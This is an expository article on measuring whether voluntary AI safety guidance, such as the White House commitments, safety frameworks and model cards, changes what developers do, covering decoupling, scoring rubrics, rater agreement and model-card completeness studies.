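# Measuring whether published AI safety guidance changes what developers do

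## What guidance asks for and what would count as a change

Voluntary guidance on AI safety is published advice, templates, frameworks and commitments on how to build and release AI systems safely, which no law obliges developers to follow. Governments, standards bodies, academic researchers and AI companies all write it. Much of AI policy worldwide relies on it, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), partly because it lets companies try different approaches and can work across countries with different legal systems. But companies face no penalty for ignoring it, or for signing up and then carrying on as before. Anyone who relies on it therefore has reason to ask whether it changes what developers do.

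Researchers have more often studied the easier question of whether a tool is usable. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviews 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, including documentation templates, workshop guides and fairness-testing software. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, meaning how easily a practitioner could work with the tool, and most were small qualitative lab studies. Few dealt with effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which someone can establish a causal relationship between using a tool in a given context and the outcome its designers wanted. They found no evidence of use for seven of the 27 tools.

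### The kinds of guidance

Documentation templates are the simplest kind of guidance. A model card is a short document describing a model's uses, training, evaluation and limitations. A group of mostly Google researchers proposed the format in 2019. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, describing how it was made, what it contains and how others should use it. The template supplies headings and the developer fills them in. A developer that ran no safety tests can truthfully complete the evaluation section by saying so. The hope is that having to write this will lead a team to run the tests.

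Risk frameworks describe a process. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists desirable outcomes under each, from which an organization chooses those that suit it. Organizations don't sign the framework and NIST doesn't certify them against it, so even counting its users is hard.

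Commitments to governments, by contrast, have named signatories and dates. In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from seven AI companies, covering the safety of products before release, the security of systems and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The central promise is that each signatory will publish a framework for handling severe risks from its most advanced models.

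The remaining kind of guidance is a framework that a developer writes for itself. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version tied levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company needed before it could continue training or release a model. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The ability to revise matters for measurement because a developer can come into compliance with its own framework by changing either what it does or the framework itself.

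These kinds overlap. A company may test a model because its own framework requires the test, publish that framework because of the Seoul commitments, and report the results in a model card. One page of results then counts as compliance with three pieces of guidance, and a researcher who wants to credit one of them has to separate its effect from those of the other two.

### Five levels of uptake

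Uptake means any use of guidance by a developer. The term is too broad to measure as a whole, but it can be divided into five levels: awareness, endorsement, documentation, changed practice and changed outcome. The first White House commitment, on testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, is a good example for illustrating these levels. The commitment uses the term red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do harmful things to find out whether it can. Signatories promised to use both their own staff and outsiders, and to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, autonomous control of systems, societal risks and national security.

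Awareness requires only that the people who decide on a release know the advice exists. Surveys and interviews can establish this if they reach those people. A company's policy staff may know the commitments well while the engineers who schedule the tests have never read them. Download counts for a guidance document are poor evidence because they do not record who read it or what that person decides.

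Endorsement is a public statement of support, such as a signature or a press release. The evidence is dated and easy to collect, but it has to be read closely to establish exactly what the company endorsed. The July 2023 White House text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a signatory could release a weaker model with no red-teaming without breaking its promise. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which covered far more of what a smaller developer might release.

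At the level of documentation, the developer publishes a testing policy or a report of results. The evidence is the dated document, preferably with an archived copy, since companies edit and remove pages. A report that names the model version, the testers, the risk areas, the time they had and what they found is stronger evidence than a statement such as "We red-team our models before release", because it is hard to produce without having done the work. Even a detailed report does not show whether the results influenced the release.

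A developer has changed its practice if it tests differently than it would have without the guidance, for example by covering more risk areas, testing earlier, or giving outside testers access to the model while there is still time to delay its release. Public documents rarely show whether this has happened. Better evidence includes dated test logs, contracts with outside testers, staff hours, and confirmation that customers received the version that was tested. These show what the developer did, but to call it a change, a researcher also needs evidence of what the developer did before the guidance appeared and reason to believe that it would not have made the change anyway.

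The last level, changed outcome, is whether fewer dangerous abilities reach people who would misuse them, which is the purpose of the testing. Catastrophic misuse is rare, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about anyone's red-teaming. Researchers have to settle for intermediate outcomes, such as how often an independent team can get a released model to help with a simulated attack, and whether that rate fell after the developer changed its tests.

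Developers do not always reach the levels in order. An engineer at a company that has never endorsed any guidance may read the NIST framework and add a test, which changes practice without endorsement or documentation. Evidence for one level still does not establish a later one, because a company can sign a commitment without running any tests, and can run tests without making its product safer.

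### Paper compliance and decoupling

Paper compliance is producing the documents or statements that guidance asks for without changing the underlying work. The developer reaches the documentation level but goes no further. Sociologists have studied the same pattern in schools, hospitals and corporations for about fifty years. They call it decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal policies and its daily practice.

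The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organization's formal structure, its blueprint of offices, programs and policies, from what its members do all day. They argued that many organizations adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, whereas the older view held that organizations adopt them to help coordinate work. A firm with the expected department or policy gains legitimacy and resources whether or not that department or policy works. But the expected structure can interfere with the work, since general rules fit particular cases badly. Enforcing the rules strictly would hamper the organization, and inspecting closely would create a public record of its inconsistency. So it keeps the structure, lets the work proceed separately, and avoids checking closely whether the two match.

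Several of the symptoms Meyer and Rowan list matter directly for measurement. Goals become vague and describe activities instead of results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Performance data disappear from view. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and outsiders such as accrediting bodies and government agencies accept this because taking credentials at face value is more comfortable than checking them. Organizations in the same industry end up with similar formal structures but quite different practices. If that holds for AI, similar safety frameworks are no evidence that companies test their models in similar ways. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with research and development units, and the safety of a new AI model is about as hard to judge as any output they had in mind.

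Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how paperwork comes to define compliance. Her 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, dealt with American employers after the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers responded by creating visible structures such as new offices and posts, and the structures that gained legitimacy spread to other employers. Scholars often call the result symbolic compliance. *Organizations and Law* (2024), an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists the three features of a law that, in her account, leave organizations to work out its meaning: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. Voluntary AI guidance tends to share all three, and its enforcement is weaker than that of any statute.

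*Rivers of Law and Contested Terrain* (Edelman, 2004) reports that internal grievance procedures, once found mainly in unionized workplaces, had spread to more than 80% of American workplaces. Some organizations used them to investigate complaints seriously, while in others they were shams. Courts seldom checked which kind an employer had, and came to treat the existence of a procedure as a point in the employer's favor. Employers had in effect helped to write the test that courts applied to them. A researcher who bases a scoring scheme on whatever leading AI companies already publish runs the same risk of letting those companies shape the test they are scored on.

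Both accounts concern policies that people do not practice, a gap that Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell call policy–practice decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), they argued that a different gap, means–ends decoupling, had become more common and more consequential. In means–ends decoupling, an organization faithfully does what its policy prescribes, but the activity has little to do with the goal. A developer that promises to red-team and never does so shows policy–practice decoupling, while one that spends weeks red-teaming with questions that no competent attacker would ask shows means–ends decoupling. In terms of uptake, the first failure falls between documentation and practice, and the second between practice and outcome. Inside evidence such as logs, contracts and staff hours would therefore expose the first failure but make the second look like a success.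 Bromley and Powell also describe harms from means–ends decoupling, including increasingly complex internal structures and resources that drift away from the organization's core goals.

Paper compliance does not require bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without intent. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working on generative AI, similarly traces some decoupling to individuals who face high uncertainty, poorly defined roles and incentives that conflict with the stated principles. Paper compliance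 is a matter of documents and work, so a researcher can establish it without proving what anyone intended.

### The effect as a difference

Behavioral change, in the sense that matters here, is a difference in what developers do that would not have occurred without the guidance. Simple notation makes the definition exact. Let *Y* be some measure of conduct, such as the number of risk areas, out of ten, that a developer tests before release. Write *Y*₁ for what the developer did in the world where the guidance exists, and *Y*₀ for its counterfactual: what the same developer would have done over the same period had the guidance not existed. Then

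effect = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀.

Nobody can observe *Y*₀. A compliance score, *S*, counts what a scorer could find in the documents, so it does not measure *Y*₁ directly. The four developers below are invented, but each represents a situation that could arise in a real study.

| Developer | Tests with guidance (*Y*₁) | Tests without it (*Y*₀) | Published score (*S*) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tested thoroughly all along | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
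| B: wrote a policy and changed nothing | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| C: changed a lot and published little | 6 | 1 | 2 | +5 |
| D: moved testers over to writing reports | 5 | 6 | 8 | −1 |

The average score is 6.75 out of ten and the average effect is 1. The guidance had a good effect only on the developer with the lowest score.

Critics worry about developers like B, which comply only on paper, but developers like A, which already did what the guidance asks, may more often explain high scores that the guidance didn't cause. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, from March 2023, described outside experts probing the model for dangerous capabilities four months before the company promised the White House to do such testing. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before the Seoul commitments. Companies find it easiest to sign up to what they already do, and Wang and colleagues suspect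 that this is part of why the earliest White House signatories scored higher than later ones. Companies can also score points for practices that don't apply to them. In the same study, some that make no audio or image models earned points for watermarking them.

C's situation arises because developers often keep good practice private. Security measures are the clearest case, since publishing them in detail can weaken them. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories did not promise to publish what they did, so a company that scores zero on a scale that counts only public evidence may have done nothing or may have acted without disclosing it.

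Even a good record of conduct before and after the guidance can hide its effect if the guidance prevented a decline. Suppose that without the guidance, A would have cut its testing from nine risk areas to five under pressure from faster competitors. *Y*₀ is then 5 and the effect is 4, although the recorded number stays at nine. The condition "had the guidance not existed" also differs from "had this developer not signed". If a published commitment leads rivals to test more to keep up, comparing signatories with non-signatories will understate the effect of the guidance. Methods of estimating *Y*₀ such as difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group, have the same problem.

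### What documents are worth without a change in practice

Documentation can be useful even when it doesn't change a developer's practice, because other people rely on it. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models is better off if one developer discloses in its model card that it never tested the model on children, even though writing this down didn't change how the developer works. In the example that Berman and colleagues give, the stated aims of dataset documentation are transparency, less misuse of data and more accountability. An accurate document largely achieves the first of these by itself. Evaluators still need to ask whether the developer would have disclosed the same facts without the guidance.

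Formal adoption can also come first and real change later. Meyer and Rowan called formal structures ceremonial but did not think the ceremony fraudulent. They observed that people who publicly support a structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage." *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes ethics workers in technology companies as trying to reconnect policy with practice from the inside and not accepting a merely symbolic role. They can cite a signed commitment in a meeting about a release date. Written commitments can also gain legal force. In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which made a voluntary practice a legal duty. The grievance procedures Edelman studied also gained legal weight, over roughly three decades, though mostly to the advantage of the employers who had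 set them up.

This possibility makes a single measurement hard to interpret. A developer that has published a testing policy but not changed its practice a year later may be at an early stage or may not intend to go further, and only a second measurement can show which. To avoid waiting indefinitely for a change, a researcher can set a deadline, before collecting any data, by which practice should match the policy. For red-teaming, the developer's next major model release is a natural deadline.

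## Turning guidance into questions that can be scored

Two people who read the White House commitments could easily disagree about whether a company has kept them. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the text does not define empowerment. Before scoring a document like this, a researcher has to break it into indicators, which are specific questions usually answered yes or no. A rubric is the full set of indicators with the rules for scoring them.

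Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each one, for 480 scores in total. They published a written reason for every score, so readers can check their judgments and redo the arithmetic.

### Writing the indicators

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in only about three pages and mixes promises with reasons for making them. Wang and colleagues tied every indicator to a passage of that text, so that they scored companies only on what the companies had promised. They wrote between two and seven indicators for each commitment. The red-teaming commitment has three, for internal testing, external testing and coverage of the listed risk areas.

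Each indicator also needs a criterion for how much is enough to earn the point. For internal red-teaming, a company had to describe tests by its own staff that covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but got no point because it did not say that they covered those areas. For external red-teaming, a company had to describe an organized exercise with outside experts. IBM hired an outside firm to test its Granite model but got no point because it published too little about how the firm worked. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in August 2023. Other scorers could reasonably have decided all five external red-teaming cases the other way.

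When a promise is vaguer, scorers have to supply more of the criteria themselves. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point for empowering trust and safety teams only if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, but failed because its documents did not mention a trust and safety team. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers had decided to credit helpful steps without subtracting points for harmful ones. They doubt that commitments this vague mean much, and they recommend that governments state in advance what evidence would show that a company has kept its promise.

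Splitting a promise into parts can change what it requires. The fourth White House commitment concerns bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies could either set up a bounty, contest or prize for their AI systems or add those systems to an existing bounty program. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did what it had promised could get one point out of two. Google extended its existing program, Inflection set up a new one because it had none, and both scored 50%. The average score for this commitment is 34%. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies (50%) kept the promise, though some of their bounties may have been too weak to be much use.

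Putting several requirements into one indicator causes the opposite problem. The indicator on risk coverage gives a point only to developers that cover all five areas. Google tested for a broad range of risks but did not cover the effects of tool use, so it got the same zero as Palantir, for which the scorers found no red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed, although the published reason for Anthropic's point does not mention tool use.

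A researcher could find many of these problems by piloting the criteria on two or three companies, then settle the criteria before scoring the rest. Wang and colleagues instead refined theirs as they found disagreements, which risks letting the companies' own documents shape the test.

### Deciding what counts as evidence

Wang and colleagues set a cut-off date of December 31, 2024, and used only what companies had deliberately published, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta. They first collected blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies by hand. Then, for each of the 480 pairs, they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator,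 and they read the pages it returned. This wording is better at finding evidence that a company met an indicator than evidence that it fell short.

These rules make the companies comparable, but each has a drawback. Using only company documents is fair in one sense, because every company controls what it publishes, but it rewards companies that publicize their work and leaves out the sources most likely to reveal a broken promise. Scoring one flagship model keeps the work manageable, but the White House asked for reports on all significant new models within scope, so a company could document its flagship well and neglect the others without losing points. The cut-off date is hard to enforce because many web pages are undated. Several cited pages have only an access date in May 2025, and without archived copies nobody can confirm what they contained five months earlier.

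Companies scored zero when evidence was missing. One indicator covered whether companies had a program to detect insiders who might steal model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Stability AI got zero because the scorers found nothing, Meta because it had stated an intention without showing that it had acted on it, and IBM because it sells related security services to customers but does not clearly say that it uses them for its own models. Only the written reasons record these differences. A researcher can keep them in the data by recording "partial evidence", "no evidence found" and "does not apply" as separate codes, and converting the codes to points only at the end.

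Asking the companies also helps. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI companies' openness and was the model for Wang and colleagues' method, each company received its draft scores. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for an average of 19 of the 100 indicators. Wang and colleagues don't describe doing this, so they may have given some zeros because they missed a document.

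### Scoring every pair twice

Two of the authors independently scored all 480 pairs and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All the authors then discussed the other 117 and agreed on a final score for each. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but some of it is luck. Two people who answered at random, each saying yes 95% of the time, would agree on about 90% of the questions. Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, corrects for this:

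*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when scorers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Wang and colleagues do not report a kappa, but their figures allow an estimate. About 53% of the final scores are yes. Assume that each scorer also said yes 53% of the time in the first round. By chance alone, both would say yes on 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% of pairs and both would say no on 0.47 × 0.47 = 22%, so chance agreement is about 50%. Then

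*κ* = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

The result does not depend much on the assumption. If both scorers had said yes 63% of the time, kappa would be 0.48.

The Landis and Koch scale, which researchers use most, classes a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate agreement. Its labels are conventions, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study that applies them to agreement about shoulder injuries, calls them arbitrary. On the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, 0.51 is weak. McHugh (2012), in a guide to agreement statistics for health researchers, argues that any kappa below 0.60 is inadequate. Wang and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", a label that Landis and Koch use only for a kappa above 0.60. The first edition of the transparency index reached that level, with 85.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67.

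With 480 pairs, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.43 to 0.59. The real uncertainty is greater because the formula treats the pairs as independent, but a single judgment, such as deciding that a company makes no image or audio models, could determine the scores for four indicators.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, because chance agreement is very high if nearly all the answers are the same. McHugh cites a laboratory comparison in which agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.56, and recommends calculating both percent agreement and kappa.

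The final scores came out of discussion, so neither figure describes their reliability. A new pair of scorers could measure it by applying the finished criteria to a sample of companies. Until someone does, small gaps between companies mean little. IBM, for example, finished one point ahead of Nvidia, but the scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

### What the companies scored

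OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with four points (13%). The individual scores in Wang and colleagues' appendix add up to 255 points out of 480, an average of 53.1%, although their abstract in the conference proceedings gives 52%. The table is recounted from the individual scores. Its last column shows the points companies received for indicators that the scorers judged did not apply to them.

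| Commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Share | Points by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 33 of 64 | 52% | 0 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% | 3 |
| Third-party reporting (bug bounties) | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% | 0 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% | 33 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% | 0 |
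| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | 0 |
| All | 30 | 255 of 480 | 53% | 36 |

The averages obscure large differences between individual practices. Under public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps market the models. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing.

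Some indicators don't distinguish between the companies. All 16 got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and none got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Two information-sharing indicators favor members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, who got both points simply for being members. The six members took the top six places, averaging 74% against 40% for the other companies. Removing those two indicators shrinks the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30, so they account for only a small part of it.

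### Points for commitments that do not apply

Watermarking has by far the highest score, but more than half of its points were given by default. The commitment is to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example by embedding a hidden mark in them. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced either, and the scorers gave each of them all four points. Amazon got one point in the same way, for audio. Counting Amazon's default point, the other eight companies got 27 of 32 possible points, or 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

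Default points distort comparisons between companies. Adobe and Inflection both finished with 11 points. Adobe earned its four watermarking points by building tools that record where an image came from, and Inflection got the same four for making no images. Apple generates images and had said it would label them, but it got no watermarking points because it had not shown that it was doing so. If Apple had made no image or audio models, its total score would have doubled from four points to eight.

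The paper contains two averages for model weight security, 17% and 22.9%, which differ because of how Palantir is scored. The scores in the appendix add up to 11 points out of 48, or 22.9%. Three of the 11 belong to Palantir, which got full marks because the scorers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. If Palantir gets zero instead, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%, which rounds to the 17% in the abstract. The abstract also counts 11 companies with a score of zero on this commitment, which is correct only if Palantir is one of them.

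It would be better to exclude Palantir from this commitment, since it neither protected any weights nor failed to protect them. That gives 8 out of 45, or 18%. This is a minimum, because the 37 remaining zeros mean only that the scorers found no sufficiently specific evidence. If the companies' documents are truthful, the share of these safeguards actually in place could be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

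Removing every default point from both the company's score and its maximum lowers the overall average from 53% to 49%. Palantir falls from 47% to 30% and Inflection from 37% to 27%, while Adobe's score does not change. The drawback is that companies no longer have the same maximum, so a study should state how many indicators applied to each.

### Grades and weights

Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no scores because a single clear threshold gives scorers less to disagree about, and because other researchers can later combine small indicators into more complex scales. The drawback is that these scores don't show partial efforts.

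*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks of 12 companies, all published after the Seoul summit, against 65 criteria, with seven possible grades from 0% to 100%. One criterion was whether the company has a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic got 75% for documenting a similar position in detail, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. A yes-or-no indicator would have grouped those three companies either with Anthropic or with the companies that mention no such role.

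Assigning grades requires finer judgments. In this scheme, 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed", and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between them is not always sharp. One researcher first scored each criterion and two others reviewed the score, so there was no second, independent set of scores from which to measure how often scorers would disagree about that boundary.

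The two rubrics score the same companies very differently. OpenAI gets 83% from Wang and colleagues and 33% from Stelling and colleagues, and Cohere gets 43% and 8%. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe them as aspirational. They also scored only the frameworks, leaving out model cards and research papers, partly because a paper may describe a practice that the company has since dropped. Wang and colleagues accepted many kinds of document and set a minimum standard for the vaguest promises. Readers therefore need to know the criteria before they can treat a score as evidence that a company is safe or failing.

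Scores also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Wang and colleagues counted each indicator equally, which gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total score, while bug bounties have two and make up 7%. Nothing in the White House text suggests that public reporting matters more than three times as much as bug bounties. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the overall average to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. It also moves Palantir, with 44%, ahead of Nvidia, with 42%. Palantir gets 25 of its 44 percentage points from perfect scores on watermarking and weight security, which it received by default.

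Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, which is more considered than counting indicators but depends on their judgment. No choice of weights is neutral, so a researcher can calculate the results under several sets of weights and treat any ranking that changes as unsettled.

### What the score measures

Apart from the default points, a company's score is the share of indicators for which researchers found public evidence of fulfillment at the end of 2024. The score does not measure change, and some of the evidence is older than the commitments. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on its role in a task force, for which the researchers cite a 2019 source. Two of Meta's points, for climate research and AI education, are based on pages from 2022. The red-teaming event that earned points for Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI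 was a month before those companies signed. All of these companies may have kept their promises, but they would have done these particular things anyway.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed their behavior. Without waiting for these reports, a researcher could score archived documents from before July 2023 on the same 30 indicators and compare the two scores. The difference would show how much more evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Some of it could come from companies describing old practices more fully, and some from industry-wide changes that would have happened without the White House commitments.

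## Measuring how complete model cards and datasheets are

Wang and colleagues scored only 16 companies, so they could read the documents themselves. Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models and datasets for others to download, hosted nearly three million public models in 2026, too many for anyone to read every card. Each model or dataset has a repository, a folder of files with its own web page, which displays the folder's README text file as the model card or dataset card. To measure how far developers have adopted these templates, researchers either read a sample of cards or score large numbers of them with software.

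Most of these studies report how complete the cards are, but a complete card can still be a poor one. For example, the limitations section of a speech-recognition model's card is present if it contains any text. It is specific if it gives details, such as that the model makes twice as many errors with children's voices, rather than only a general warning about bias. It is accurate if the error rate for children is in fact twice as high, and useful if it helps a school choose a more suitable model. Large studies have mostly measured presence, because software can detect it and human scorers can agree on it.

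### Counting sections with keywords

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest record of early practice. It covers all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, although the paper's text also gives 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

The researchers removed code, tables, images and links from each card, then searched the headings and the remaining text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as an environmental impact section. Searching headings alone would have missed a lot, because developers don't use standard ones. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

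The table gives the results for five kinds of section. The column for all repositories is calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Section | Share of the 32,111 cards | Share of all 74,970 repositories | Share of the 100 most downloaded cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 31.8% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 7.5% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 6.6% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 6.2% | 67% |
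| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 0.9% | 9% |

The right denominator depends on the question. About 5,590 cards have a limitations section, which is 17.4% of cards but 7.5% of repositories. All repositories are the better denominator for measuring uptake, because a developer who wrote no card did not follow the template either. However, this counts a student's abandoned experiment as much as a model with millions of users. The cards of the most downloaded models better show what someone choosing a model will find. A researcher could also count developers. Of the 20,455 accounts, 6,392 (31%) had published at least one card.

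Liang and colleagues support their method by reporting that the keywords assigned 89.51% of sections to a category. But this figure measures coverage, not accuracy. A program that labeled every section "training" would have a coverage of 100%. To validate a keyword search, people have to label a random sample of cards without seeing the software's answers. The comparison gives two rates: *s*, the share of real limitations sections that the software finds, and *f*, the share of cards without one that it flags anyway. If the software flags a share *q* of all cards, the true share *p* is

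*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the software finds 90% of real limitations sections and wrongly flags 5% of the other cards, the observed 17.4% implies a true share of 14.6%. If it finds only 70% but wrongly flags just 1%, the true share is 23.8%. These error rates are hypothetical, and we can't tell which figure is closer without the real ones.

Keyword searches can also count a heading with nothing useful under it. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues checked for this by hand in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). They compared the text of each section with its heading in a random sample of 378 model cards from July 2022. About 52% of the cards had a section on intended use, but 31% of all cards left it empty, so only about 21% had any text there. Text that did not belong appeared under the heading for basic model details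 in 22% of the cards. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

### Text that software wrote

Even a section with relevant text may not reflect a decision by the developer. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections (85%) matched the templates of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two Hugging Face tools that train a model and write part of its card. The tools add a section headed "Model Trained Using AutoTrain", or the AutoNLP equivalent, that includes an estimate of carbon emissions, and the keyword search counted it as an environmental impact section. The other 97 sections amount to about one for every 770 repositories.

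Software that records energy use during training may well produce a better estimate than a developer who reconstructs it afterward. But the people who changed their practice were the ones who built the tools, and someone who trained a model with AutoTrain may never have thought about emissions or read the card. For a study of whether guidance changes developers' behavior, these 542 sections are therefore evidence of only one or two product decisions at Hugging Face.

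Other sections may also contain a good deal of automatically generated text. Liang and colleagues counted it only for environmental impact, but training software also records the training settings, which are the most common topic in training sections. The share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by almost 0.3 points. Liang and colleagues attribute the fall to growing reluctance to discuss limitations, but it could also reflect the tools that newcomers used. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers strongly influenced the averages. If many of them used tools that fill in training settings and leave out limitations, the share with a limitations section would fall without any developer becoming more reluctant. Following the same accounts over time would help separate the two explanations.

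Researchers can find template text by searching for identical sentences in the cards of unrelated developers. This will work less well for text from language models, which can word every card differently. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a method for reorganizing existing cards with a language model. The study also found that 993 of the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face had a card, so among popular models, having one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Language models make filling in every section almost as easy as having a card at all.

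A repository's change history can help establish who added a section and when. This matters even when a person wrote the text, because that person may not work for the developer. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) found in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards in their sample on behalf of the models' creators.

### Reading cards by hand

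Bhat and colleagues also asked whether documents in the model card format contain more of the recommended information than other documents. They collected 132 documents in four groups:

- 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, all with more than 5,000 downloads a month;
- 24 documents from GitHub, a site for sharing software, whose authors had chosen to follow the model card format;
- 28 cards from companies;
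- 30 GitHub README files that came with a trained model but never mentioned model cards, as a baseline.

The researchers originally wanted to judge how well each document covered a topic, such as whether it described the model's scope clearly. The scorers could not agree, so the researchers switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether the information was present. Six people tested the questions on small batches of documents. After the second batch, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59. The researchers then clarified the three most disputed questions, and agreement on those three was 0.73. One author then scored all 132 documents alone.

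Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information were missing from more than half of the documents. Only 32% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, and 35% discussed ethics or bias at all. Under 10% described how the developers had tried to mitigate ethical problems, and under 10% gave measurements to support what they wrote about ethics. The mitigation result is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes that filling in a card will lead a team to do more, because mitigation is the item most closely related to developers' work.

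The company cards had the highest average on 11 questions and the GitHub model cards on eight. Hugging Face cards did little better than the baseline overall. They were less likely than other documents to cover most of the topics, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Hugging Face promotes the format with training materials and labels every README file "Model Card", whatever is in it. Bhat and colleagues conclude that this promotion is ineffective.

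The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that labeling a document a model card does not make it one in substance. It can't show how much worse the Hugging Face cards would have been without the template. The baseline covered three tasks (object detection, sentiment analysis and face generation), which the researchers chose partly because they raise ethical questions, so those developers may have had more reason to write about ethics. The better results for the other two groups are also hard to attribute to the format. The GitHub developers volunteered to use it and may have been more careful writers to begin with. The researchers found the company cards by searching the web for "model card", so companies that had never published one could not lower the average.

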